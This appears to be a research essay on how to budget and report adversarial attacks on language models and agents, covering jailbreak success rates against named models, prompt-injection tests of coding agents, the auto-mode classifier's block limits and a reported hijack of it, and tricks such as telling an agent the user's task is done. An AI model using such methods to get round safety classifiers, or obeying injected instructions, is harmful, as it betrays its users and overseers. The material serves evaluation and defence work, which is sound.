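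Even a perfect forecast applies only to the family of attacks that the evaluator sampled, because p is the chance of success for one way of generating attempts. A model may refuse a request under every random spelling change but comply at once when the request is put in a well-written role-play, and more spelling changes would not reveal this. On GPT-4.1-mini, an evaluator who tested only ADV-LLM could have forecast its success rate after 1,000 attempts, about 74%, to within one percentage point, but Jailbreak-R1 had already succeeded on 98.8% of the same requests within 200 attempts.

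## In what unit should an attack's budget be counted?

Forecasts of attack success usually count attempts, but one attempt can take fifty times as much computation as another. The choice of unit can therefore change which attack looks stronger and which model looks harder to break. For a hosted model, the most useful unit is probably the number of calls to it, because the provider can see and limit them. For a model that attackers can download, floating-point operations are a better measure of effort. Neither count includes the prompt writer's skill, which can matter more than the number of prompts tried.

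| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or attempts | Updates to a prompt, or tries at a request | The work inside each one |
| Target calls | Responses from the model under attack | Work by the attacker's own models, and the length of prompts |
| Operations | Arithmetic in every model that the attack runs | Limits on access, and prompts that somebody wrote earlier |
| Money | The bill at current prices | Unpaid labour, and changes in price |
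| Time | Hours until success | The hardware |

### The work factor

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break it. If the best known attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try every key, the attacker should expect to try about half of them, or 2¹²⁷, before finding the right one. Users accept that such a cipher is breakable in principle because the attack needs far more computation than anyone has. Ehghaghi and colleagues want claims about language models to take the same form. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

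Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design, and they set a cipher's work factor by the known attack that needs the least computation. The second rule is hard to apply to language models. The computation used by one attack is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to break the model, because somebody may find a more efficient one. A cipher's work factor becomes credible after many people have spent years looking for shortcuts, and few language models stay in service that long.

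Attacks can also need more compute because an obstacle slows current methods without making the model safer. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared attacks on models behind a filter that rejects unnatural text. Their filter used counts of word pairs, which are quick to look up. A filter that scored prompts with a language model would force attackers to run that model on every trial, and they feared that researchers would mistake the extra compute for robustness.

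### Steps, tokens and time

Attacks that refine a prompt over several steps tend to succeed early or not at all. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an attack that explores a tree of rewritten prompts. On Claude Fable 5, 247 of its 477 successes came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. By the third step, new successes were far fewer. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 had no refinement steps, so a cap on steps would not have limited it.

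Steps and calls also vary in length. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plotted attack success against the average number of tokens per query. Two attacks had high success rates but used many more tokens than three others with competitive rates. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the plot shows the unequal budgets but doesn't correct for them.

The time an attack takes depends on the machine. Boreiko and colleagues found that one attack stopped after a minute by default, which lets it search more on a faster processor, so they limited its operations instead. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, a gradient-based attack took 3 to 10 hours to run ten steps on 200 requests on one graphics card, while attacks based on templates or rewriting took half an hour to an hour. Attackers may still care more about hours than operations if they have a deadline or expect the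 provider to fix the weakness soon.

The unit can even change the best way to run an attack. An attacker who sends random variations of a request can take one response to each variation or several. If every response costs the same, Biroli shows that one response per variation is the best choice, because several responses to a bad wording are likely to fail together. Measured in operations, a second response to the same prompt is cheaper, since the model can reuse its work from reading the prompt. Let r be the cost of reading the prompt, as a multiple of the cost of writing one response. Then N variations with M responses each cost

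C = N(r + M)

With Biroli's fitted parameters, the best number of responses per wording, M, is 1.3 when r is 0.1, about 4 when r is 1 and about 9 when r is 4. An attacker limited by calls should spread them over as many wordings as possible, while one limited by computation should try a few responses to each wording.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the operations in every model that an attack uses. They approximate the cost of one forward pass as

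C ≈ 2NL

where N is now the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 100 tokens therefore needs about 1.4 trillion operations. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

They compared three kinds of attack. In each step, the template-based attack puts the request into a ready-made template, gets one response and has a judge check it. The rewriting attack does the same but also uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the last response. The gradient-based attack computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate prompts on the target before it asks for a response. If the gradient counts as three forward passes, this search takes 131 passes per step, or about 183 trillion operations for a 7-billion-parameter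 model and a 100-token prompt. Generating a 250-token response takes 3.5 trillion operations.

To draw a risk-compute curve, an evaluator varies the number of steps allowed, λ, and calculates two quantities for each value. The risk R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps. The average compute per request is

C̄(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (cost of steps 1 to min(λ, tᵢ) on request i)

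where n is the number of requests and tᵢ is the step at which request i first succeeded. A request costs nothing more after its first success. The curve plots R against C̄. For example, suppose an attack costs 10 units per step and there are four requests. One succeeds at step 1, one at step 2, one at step 4 and one never.

| Steps allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
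| Average compute per request | 10 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues derive two summary numbers from the curve. One is the compute to 50% risk, the smallest C̄ at which at least half of the requests have succeeded, here 17.5 units. If the attack never reaches 50%, they record it as infinite. Because this number averages over all requests, including the failures, it understates the compute used per success. At 17.5 units, the attacker has used 70 units on four requests and broken two, which is 35 units per success.

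The other number, average efficiency, measures how much risk the attacker gains for the compute spent. It uses the whole curve, so it can distinguish two attacks that both fall short of 50%. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the largest C̄. In the example this gives 0.35, which is the average height of the curve. The published values are in risk per trillion operations, so they must include a further division by compute.

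### What it took to break ten models

The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack had at most ten queries per request and ran with ten random seeds on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a second list. The next table shows the HarmBench results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with compute in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Compute to 50%, 0.5B | Compute to 50%, 7B | ASR after ten queries, 0.5B | ASR after ten queries, 7B |
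|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Template-based | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater model size protects strongly against the gradient-based attack but little against templates. But most of the twentyfold rise in operations for the gradient-based attack follows from the formula used to count them. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it counts as 14 times as many operations, even if the attack needs no more steps. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resisted it. If the work factor is set by the attack that needs the fewest operations, the relevant increase is from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations.

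Extra training did not always increase the compute an attack needed. Tulu 3, another model family, has public versions from several stages of training. Against the version trained on example conversations, neither the gradient-based nor the rewriting attack reached a 50% success rate within ten queries, and the template attack needed 52.4 trillion operations. After two more stages, the template attack needed 25.7 trillion, and its success rate had risen from 50% to 90%.

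The curves also showed differences that can't be seen in a single success rate. Under the rewriting attack, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra safety training was easier to break than the ordinary version at low compute and harder at high compute. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% success against the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. It was lowest for cybercrime requests and highest for harassment requests.

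An attacker can also run the compute-heavy part of an attack on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a gradient-based method to prepare prompts on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then sent them to a different, 8-billion-parameter model. After ten steps, 15% of requests had succeeded. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more compute of the same kind would probably have added little.

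The study's main weakness is its cap of ten queries. An infinite compute to 50% means only that the attack did not reach 50% success within ten queries, and the gradient-based attack normally runs for 500 steps. The cap also makes comparisons at equal compute unfair. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the search in ten gradient steps takes as many operations as the target needs to write more than 500 responses, but the template attack had to stop after ten queries. With the same compute, the template attack might have come close to 100%.

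The absolute operation counts are also doubtful. The judge had 8 billion parameters and read at least 1,800 tokens on average, so by the formula one judgement takes about 29 trillion operations. That is more than the template attack's total of 8.2 trillion on the smallest model, so the published totals cannot include a full judgement for every request. Including one at every step would shrink the ratio between the high-compute and low-compute attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that operation counts leave out memory and delay, that automated judges make mistakes, and that none of the attacks adapted to a specific defence. They also did not test commercial models.

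### Curves with a ceiling

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also put success on a scale of operations. They tested four types of attack: optimisation, rewriting, repeated sampling and a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines prompts. To each curve of success against compute they fitted a saturating exponential. A curve of that kind has the form

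S(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/k))

where S_max is the ceiling and k sets how quickly success approaches it. Every additional k operations cuts the remaining distance to the ceiling by 63%. Under a power law for the failure rate, equal reductions require equal multiplications of compute, and success keeps creeping toward 100%.

The difference is hard to see at small budgets. In the next table, the exponential has a ceiling of 80% and a k of 10, and the power law matches it at 10 and 20 units of compute.

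| Compute | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential | 50.6% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Power law | 50.6% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |

An evaluator who tested a few hundred requests and stopped at 40 units could not tell the curves apart, yet under one the attack is nearly finished, while under the other it will succeed on most of the remaining requests. Either shape can be right, depending on the data. For a single request with a fixed per-attempt success probability, the restart formula is a saturating exponential with a ceiling of 100%. Averaging over requests of very different difficulty produces the slower curve that Hughes and colleagues measured. An attack that refines one prompt may also run out of useful changes, which would give it a ceiling below 100%.

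*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a third shape. For attacks on language models that classify text, it models the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), as 10ᵇ · κᵃ, where ρ is the success rate and κ the compute. If a is 0.5, a hundred times more compute multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the success rate from 1% to about 9%, or from 50% to 91%. The success rate therefore follows a power law in compute when it is near zero, and the failure rate follows one when success is near 100%.

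Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on prompting tended to use compute more efficiently than those based on optimisation, and that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. Boreiko and colleagues had ranked attacks in nearly the opposite order. After they adapted five attacks to their filter, the average success rate over ten open models was 82% for an attack that searches at random for a better prompt ending, 24% for a gradient-based attack and 13% for a rewriting attack.

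Two differences may explain much of the conflict. Boreiko and colleagues ranked attacks by the success they finally reached, while Wang and colleagues compared how efficiently they used compute. An attack that starts slowly can rank low on efficiency but high on final success. The random-search attack also starts from a long template prepared in advance, and counting operations leaves out the work of preparing it.

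### Equal calls to the target

Nobody outside the provider knows how many operations a closed model uses. He, Wen and colleagues (*Fair ASR*, 2026) therefore compared attacks by their calls to the target, much as Cinà and colleagues capped passes through image classifiers. They point out that every black-box attack has to call the target, that anyone can count the calls, and that repeated harmful requests risk a rate limit or a suspended account. Each response counts as one call, including responses requested together or discarded as part of a warm-up. Calls to the attacker's own model go in a separate column.

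He and colleagues re-ran 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 100 target calls per request. The ranking changed with the number of calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tree-search attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for the random variations of Hughes and colleagues. Within 100 calls, the random variations succeeded on 96.0% and the tree-search attack on 91.5%.

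Simple attacks also did better than their reputation suggests. Averaged over five target models, random variations succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that use a second model to write prompts. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 90.7% with at most eight calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, one template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, a higher rate than either the random variations or a popular rewriting attack reached in ten calls.

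ReNeLLM, the exception among the attacks that use a second model, succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of only 3.9 target calls. It saves target calls by checking each rewritten request with a filter, and rewriting again if the filter rejects it, before sending anything to the target. In a second experiment on five models, with at most 20 target calls, ReNeLLM succeeded on 57% of requests and averaged 18.7 calls to the attacker's model. Tree search succeeded on 39% and averaged 49.6. A budget counted only in target calls would omit the calls to the attacker's model.

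He and colleagues note that their unit also ignores tokens, prices and the work of writing templates. The unit suits attackers who must use a provider's service. For a downloaded model, calls to the target matter only for the computation they use.

### Money, skill and the attacking model

Counting the budget in money puts different kinds of cost on one scale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as a recipe that works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as biological weapons. They combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 recipes and tested them on commercial models in July 2026. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

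Timm and colleagues found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost for those models. For example, if 1,000 independent random recipes all fail, the true success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to need more than 300 recipes. The bound applies only to attackers who search the same way with the same toolkit. They left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which they say are often more effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run.

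They then asked one experienced tester to choose 500 recipes by hand from the same techniques. The next table compares the two searches.

| Model | Random recipes that worked | Expert's recipes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

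The expert's recipes worked 12 times as often as those from random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting the calls, operations or dollars spent on the models would not explain this difference. The two searches succeeded in almost the same fields, so the expert did not find new kinds of weakness but did better by avoiding techniques that rarely work. Random search may therefore be a fair guide to which models and fields are weakest, but it can greatly overstate the budget a skilled attacker needs.

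When an AI model writes the prompts, its ability matters in the same way. In 2025, researchers tested hundreds of pairs of attacking and target models and found that the capability gap between them predicted how often attacks succeeded. Attacking models that scored well on social science questions tended to succeed more often, which suggests that skill at persuasion helps. If the trend holds, attackers of fixed ability, including people, will do worse against more capable targets, and better open models will make existing systems easier to attack.

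A compute count reflects some of the difference between attacking models, because a larger model uses more operations per prompt, but two models of equal size can differ widely in skill. He et al. used the same 7-billion-parameter attacking model for every attack that needs one, then repeated the tests with another model of that size. This keeps the comparison between attacks fair, but the success rates for those attacks apply to an attacker with a small model from 2024. An attacker with a stronger model might need far fewer calls.

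## What stopping rules can justify a single number?

After choosing a unit for the budget, evaluators must decide when to stop the attack. Most publish one figure, such as 45% robust accuracy or a 2% attack success rate (ASR), and readers take it as a property of the model. That reading is fully justified only if the attack continues until every input on which it has failed is mathematically proven robust. Other stopping rules support narrower claims about one attack, one kind of attacker or one set of test cases.

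### Doubling the number of steps

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting attack success against the number of steps, on at least a few inputs, and adding steps until the curve levels off. They then advise doubling the number of steps, and if success does not rise, they consider the number "probably sufficient". They give no universal figure because the number needed varies so much. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a bound of 8, gradient attacks with a step size of 1 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and some cases have needed a million gradient steps.

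The doubling test suits the steps within one PGD run, which usually stop helping early. It works badly when the share of requests still unbroken falls as a slow power of the number of attempts. Suppose that share falls as N^(−0.1) after N attempts and has reached 50%. Doubling the attempts multiplies it by 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, which leaves 46.7%. An evaluator could mistake this drop of about three points for a plateau, but a thousandfold increase in attempts would halve the share to 25%.

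More generally, if the unbroken share S falls as N^(−b), doubling the attempts breaks a further

S · (1 − 2^(−b))

With b = 0.1, doubling breaks 6.7% of the unbroken requests, so a gain of one point means about 15% of all requests are still unbroken but will eventually be broken. With b = 0.4, the same gain means only about 4% are. A rule such as "stop when doubling adds less than a point" can therefore leave very different shares of breakable requests unbroken, depending on b.

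A stricter rule, which requires that doubling the attempts produce no new success, can be met by chance when the list of requests is short. With 50 requests in the example, 25 are unbroken when the evaluator doubles the attempts, and the chance that all 25 stay unbroken is 0.933²⁵, or 18%. With 200 requests, the chance is 0.1%.

The evaluator also has to double each part of the budget separately. The network of Hendrycks and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when the attack went from 20 steps to 100, so it would have passed the test for steps, yet a thousand restarts lowered its accuracy by more than four points. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking random starts at least once, and cite earlier work in which at least ten were effective. Passing the doubling test shows that a slightly longer run of the same attack would have given about the same figure. The test cannot detect a false plateau,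 because a broken attack gives the same figure when its budget is doubled.

### A fixed suite of attacks

Another option is to run a public package such as AutoAttack and stop when it finishes. The main benefit is comparability. If two adversarially trained networks differ by two points under the same package, the gap cannot be due to one team tuning its attack harder than the other.

Carlini and colleagues objected to this kind of evaluation before AutoAttack existed. Researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only on existing defences, so there is a good chance they will work poorly on a new one. For example, the noisy multi-resolution classifier had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 11.3% under attacks adapted to it. A fixed suite can therefore rank defences of the same type fairly, but it may badly overestimate the robustness of one that works differently.

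Running many attacks is not much reassurance either. Carlini and colleagues point out that the Basic Iterative Method is nearly the same as PGD apart from the random start, so running both adds little. They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, since training may have made that attack fail without making the network robust. A public attack suite carries a similar risk once developers choose defences by their scores on it.

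The figure from a suite also needs updating. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy and a new attack lowered it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want later papers to cite 80%. In 2019 they counted about one paper re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so some figures probably stood only because nobody had tried to lower them.

### Attacking until a proof closes the gap

For small classifiers, an evaluator can run an attack and a verifier on the same images, and stop work on each image when the attack finds an adversarial example or the verifier proves that none exists. If this settles every image, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both equal the true robust accuracy, which readers can interpret without knowing the compute budget.

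Tjeng and colleagues did this for four MNIST networks with the same layout, each tested at a different perturbation bound on pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact figures show how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

| Bound | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
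| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

PGD's error grew about 36-fold from the smallest bound to the largest, so its error at one bound is a poor predictor of its error at another. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the allowed range. This is likely because only a tiny part of the range then produces a wrong answer.

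In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change a network's classification of one handwritten eight, but an exact solver found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two. Unless PGD's step size becomes small enough, the image can bounce between the edges of the allowed range and never reach the corner where the solver found the mistake.

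A better attack can narrow the gap between measured accuracy and the verified lower bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three causes of overestimated accuracy in PGD. On networks trained to be provably robust, the corrections lowered measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points, and on one CIFAR-10 network they brought it within 0.46 points of the verified lower bound. An evaluator could reasonably publish a single number for that network, with an uncertainty of 0.46 points.

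Exact verification can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy under PGD. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Networks trained against stronger perturbations had higher verified accuracy but lower PGD accuracy than those trained against weaker ones, when all were tested at the same bound.

The gap between the two bounds depends more on how a network was trained than on its size. Tjeng and colleagues placed the robust accuracy of one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLU units between 97.26% and 97.27%. For another with only 500 units, the solver often hit its limit of 20 minutes per image, and they could only place the figure between 69.19% and 85.64%. Both networks had roughly 300 units per image whose state was in doubt. But the solver could rule out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes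 in advance for the larger network and none for the smaller one.

But networks that are easy to verify are often poor classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues bracketed the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units between 22.40% and 22.71% at a bound of 8, but the network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and that the best of the other defences often have far higher estimated robustness. For those networks the bracket stays wide, so reporting both ends is more informative than reporting one.

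### A budget taken from a stated attacker

A language model that samples its answers may have no fixed worst-case accuracy at which upper and lower bounds could meet. An evaluator can instead decide which attacker matters, estimate how many attempts that attacker could make, and stop the test after that many. For example, *The Decoder's Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan prompt injection test, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

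The 2.0% applies to an attacker who stops after 15 attempts. If attempts are independent and the attacker does not learn from failures, success after k times as many attempts has a ceiling:

ASR@kN ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@N)ᵏ

Success reaches this ceiling only when every case is equally hard. For Opus 5, the ceiling is 12.6% after 100 attempts and 74% after 1,000. The floor is 2.0% at both attempt counts, because 2% of the cases might be easy and the rest impossible. A reader who considers 100 attempts realistic can therefore conclude only that the success rate lies between 2.0% and 12.6%, and an attacker who learns could exceed 12.6%.

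The type of attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to resist prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pre-written attacks on two of these agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. Some of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, because the researchers tested the rewriting attackers on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model.

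A limit on attempts is most convincing when the system enforces it. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An attack can therefore trigger at most 20 blocks in a session before a person gets involved.

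But people are a weak last check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more earlier requests. The limit also applies per session rather than per attacker, so someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets a fresh set of attempts with every visitor whose agent reads it.

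This rule therefore works best for hosted models. For a model that anyone can download, Carlini and colleagues' advice to assume an attacker with unlimited patience seems right. Evaluators should also choose the attacker before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer can pick whichever budget gives an acceptable figure.

### No successes in 720 runs

Sometimes every attack fails, and the evaluator wants to know how high the true success rate could still be. By the restart formula, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

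p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures in a row, for example, the bound is about 1%.

Anthropic reports in its post that it commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

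With 720 independent trials, the bound is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack, so they may mostly succeed or fail together. If they always do, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is 4.1%. For cases in between, the effective number of trials is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

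| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

When every run fails, the data contain no information about ρ, but the bounds of 0.4% and 4.1% are still useful. If the runs are random draws, the average success rate over these 72 scenarios is below 0.4%, even if some are easier than others. The 4.1% bound applies to new scenarios of the same kind. It is an upper limit on the share in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten runs, whatever the correlation. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with new web pages needs this second bound.

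The Decoder also mentions a 0% attack success rate for browser agents over 129 scenarios. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful attack.

Attacks in the same 72 scenarios succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in its Codex agent, so they were capable of working. But against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, they succeeded in only 0.09% of runs on average, or two of 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. That left auto mode with almost nothing to block, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection it adds.

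The bound also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks people care about. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so it was testing how well they carried over to newer ones. In late August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small sample, which The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes as three variants run five times each. This does not contradict the 4.1% bound, which covers scenarios like the 72 but not attacks built for the model under test.

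In another Anthropic test, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic similarly warns that the 7% applies to that set of attacks and should not be read as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

When some attacks do succeed, their variety can help to estimate how much remains undiscovered. The method comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Take n independent samples and sort them into types. If s types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next sample belongs to a type not yet seen is about

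s/n

For example, suppose 1,000 attempts on a model produce 100 successes. Five techniques account for 94, and six others succeed once each. The chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new technique is about 6/1,000, or 0.6%, so the attacker would need roughly 170 more attempts on average to find one. An evaluator could stop when this probability falls below an agreed level.

Software testers already use this method in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program as a new species. A fuzzer will have found many paths even if it has found no crashes, so the estimate doesn't require a failure. Any input that exposes a new vulnerability would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software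 Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the estimate to a longer campaign.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to reports from people testing software before release. They prove that s/n overestimates the true chance on average, and present it as an upper bound for deciding when to release a product. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A bound that fails almost half the time is a weak safeguard, though its errors shrank with more reports.

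A guarantee for an individual sample is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ)/N )

of the true value after N samples. At 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points for 1,000 attempts and 5 points for 10,000. In the example above, the evaluator would estimate 0.6% but could guarantee only that the true value was below about 17%. Bringing the margin down to one point would take about 257,000 attempts.

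The estimate's meaning also depends on who draws the samples. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, an estimate from a fuzzer describes how often its generator would find something new, while an estimate from user reports describes how often users would. Attackers differ from both because they look for rare weaknesses on purpose, and a technique that one of them publishes can quickly become common. An attacker who builds on earlier successes also breaks the assumption that samples are independent.

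Nobody seems to have published a stopping rule of this kind for attacks on AI models. The closest work is *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses the Good–Turing method to estimate what share of the conditions a machine learning system will meet in use is missing from its data. The method requires first defining the states to count, which is also difficult for attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier tools for automated prompt injection aimed for a high success rate with few queries and left the diversity of techniques implicit. Existing lists of techniques have overlapping categories, so one successful attack might count under two headings, but the Good–Turing formula needs each success to belong to exactly one type.

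The PIPETTE experiments show how far the number of successful attacks can differ from the number of distinct ones. The experiments used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The model was then retrained on each tool's successful attacks and tested with three new attacks. Zorz reports the counts.

| Tool | Success rate during the search | Successful attacks collected | Success of the strongest new attack after retraining |
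|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

PISmith found far more attacks, but training on them gave the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording it. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, neither collection gained much variety after the early part of the search. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 is not strong evidence by itself, though the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

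When attacks repeat, the Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how the evaluator sorts successes into types. If each of the 7,132 attacks is worded slightly differently and each wording counts as a type, every type has appeared exactly once, and the formula implies that practically every future success will be a new type. If the same attacks are grouped into a dozen tricks, each used hundreds of times, the formula puts the chance that the next success is a new type at zero.

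The bound after zero successes has the same weakness. Suppose the 72 scenarios used only 20 distinct tricks, each of which either always works or never does. The evaluator would then have 20 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the share of such tricks that work would be about 14% instead of 4.1%.

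## Should assessments report success-versus-budget curves?

Assessments should report success at several budgets, and as a full curve where the data allow it. A success rate at a single budget can make a defence look much stronger or weaker than it is, and evaluators can usually draw the curve from attempts they have already made. Like a single success rate, a curve describes particular attacks rather than the model, and it does not settle whether a model is safe enough to release.

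### How one budget misleads

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried two sizes of attack on models that score text. One such model, the retriever, ranks passages for a search engine by their relevance to a query. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage ranks first. Checking this only requires comparing scores, so no judge's mistakes can distort the result.

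They trained one retriever on passages with simple edits, such as swapped characters and deleted words, and penalised it whenever an edit raised a passage's score. They then attacked it with the same kinds of edit in two searches, each keeping the best candidates at every step. The smaller search tried 64 candidates per step for up to 128 steps, or about 8,200 in all. The larger one tried 256 per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000.

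| Retriever | ASR, smaller search | ASR, larger search | Average steps, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% | 62.7 |
| Trained on edited passages | 9.28% | 78.01% | 263 |

Under the smaller search, the extra training seems to prevent nearly nine in ten successful attacks. Under the larger one, it prevents about one in five. An evaluator might consider the problem almost solved after seeing only the first result, or abandon the defence after seeing only the second, even though attacks on the trained retriever took about four times as many steps. The real ratio is higher, because the average counts every failed attack as 512 steps. The two searches differ in both length and width, so they don't show how success grows between them.

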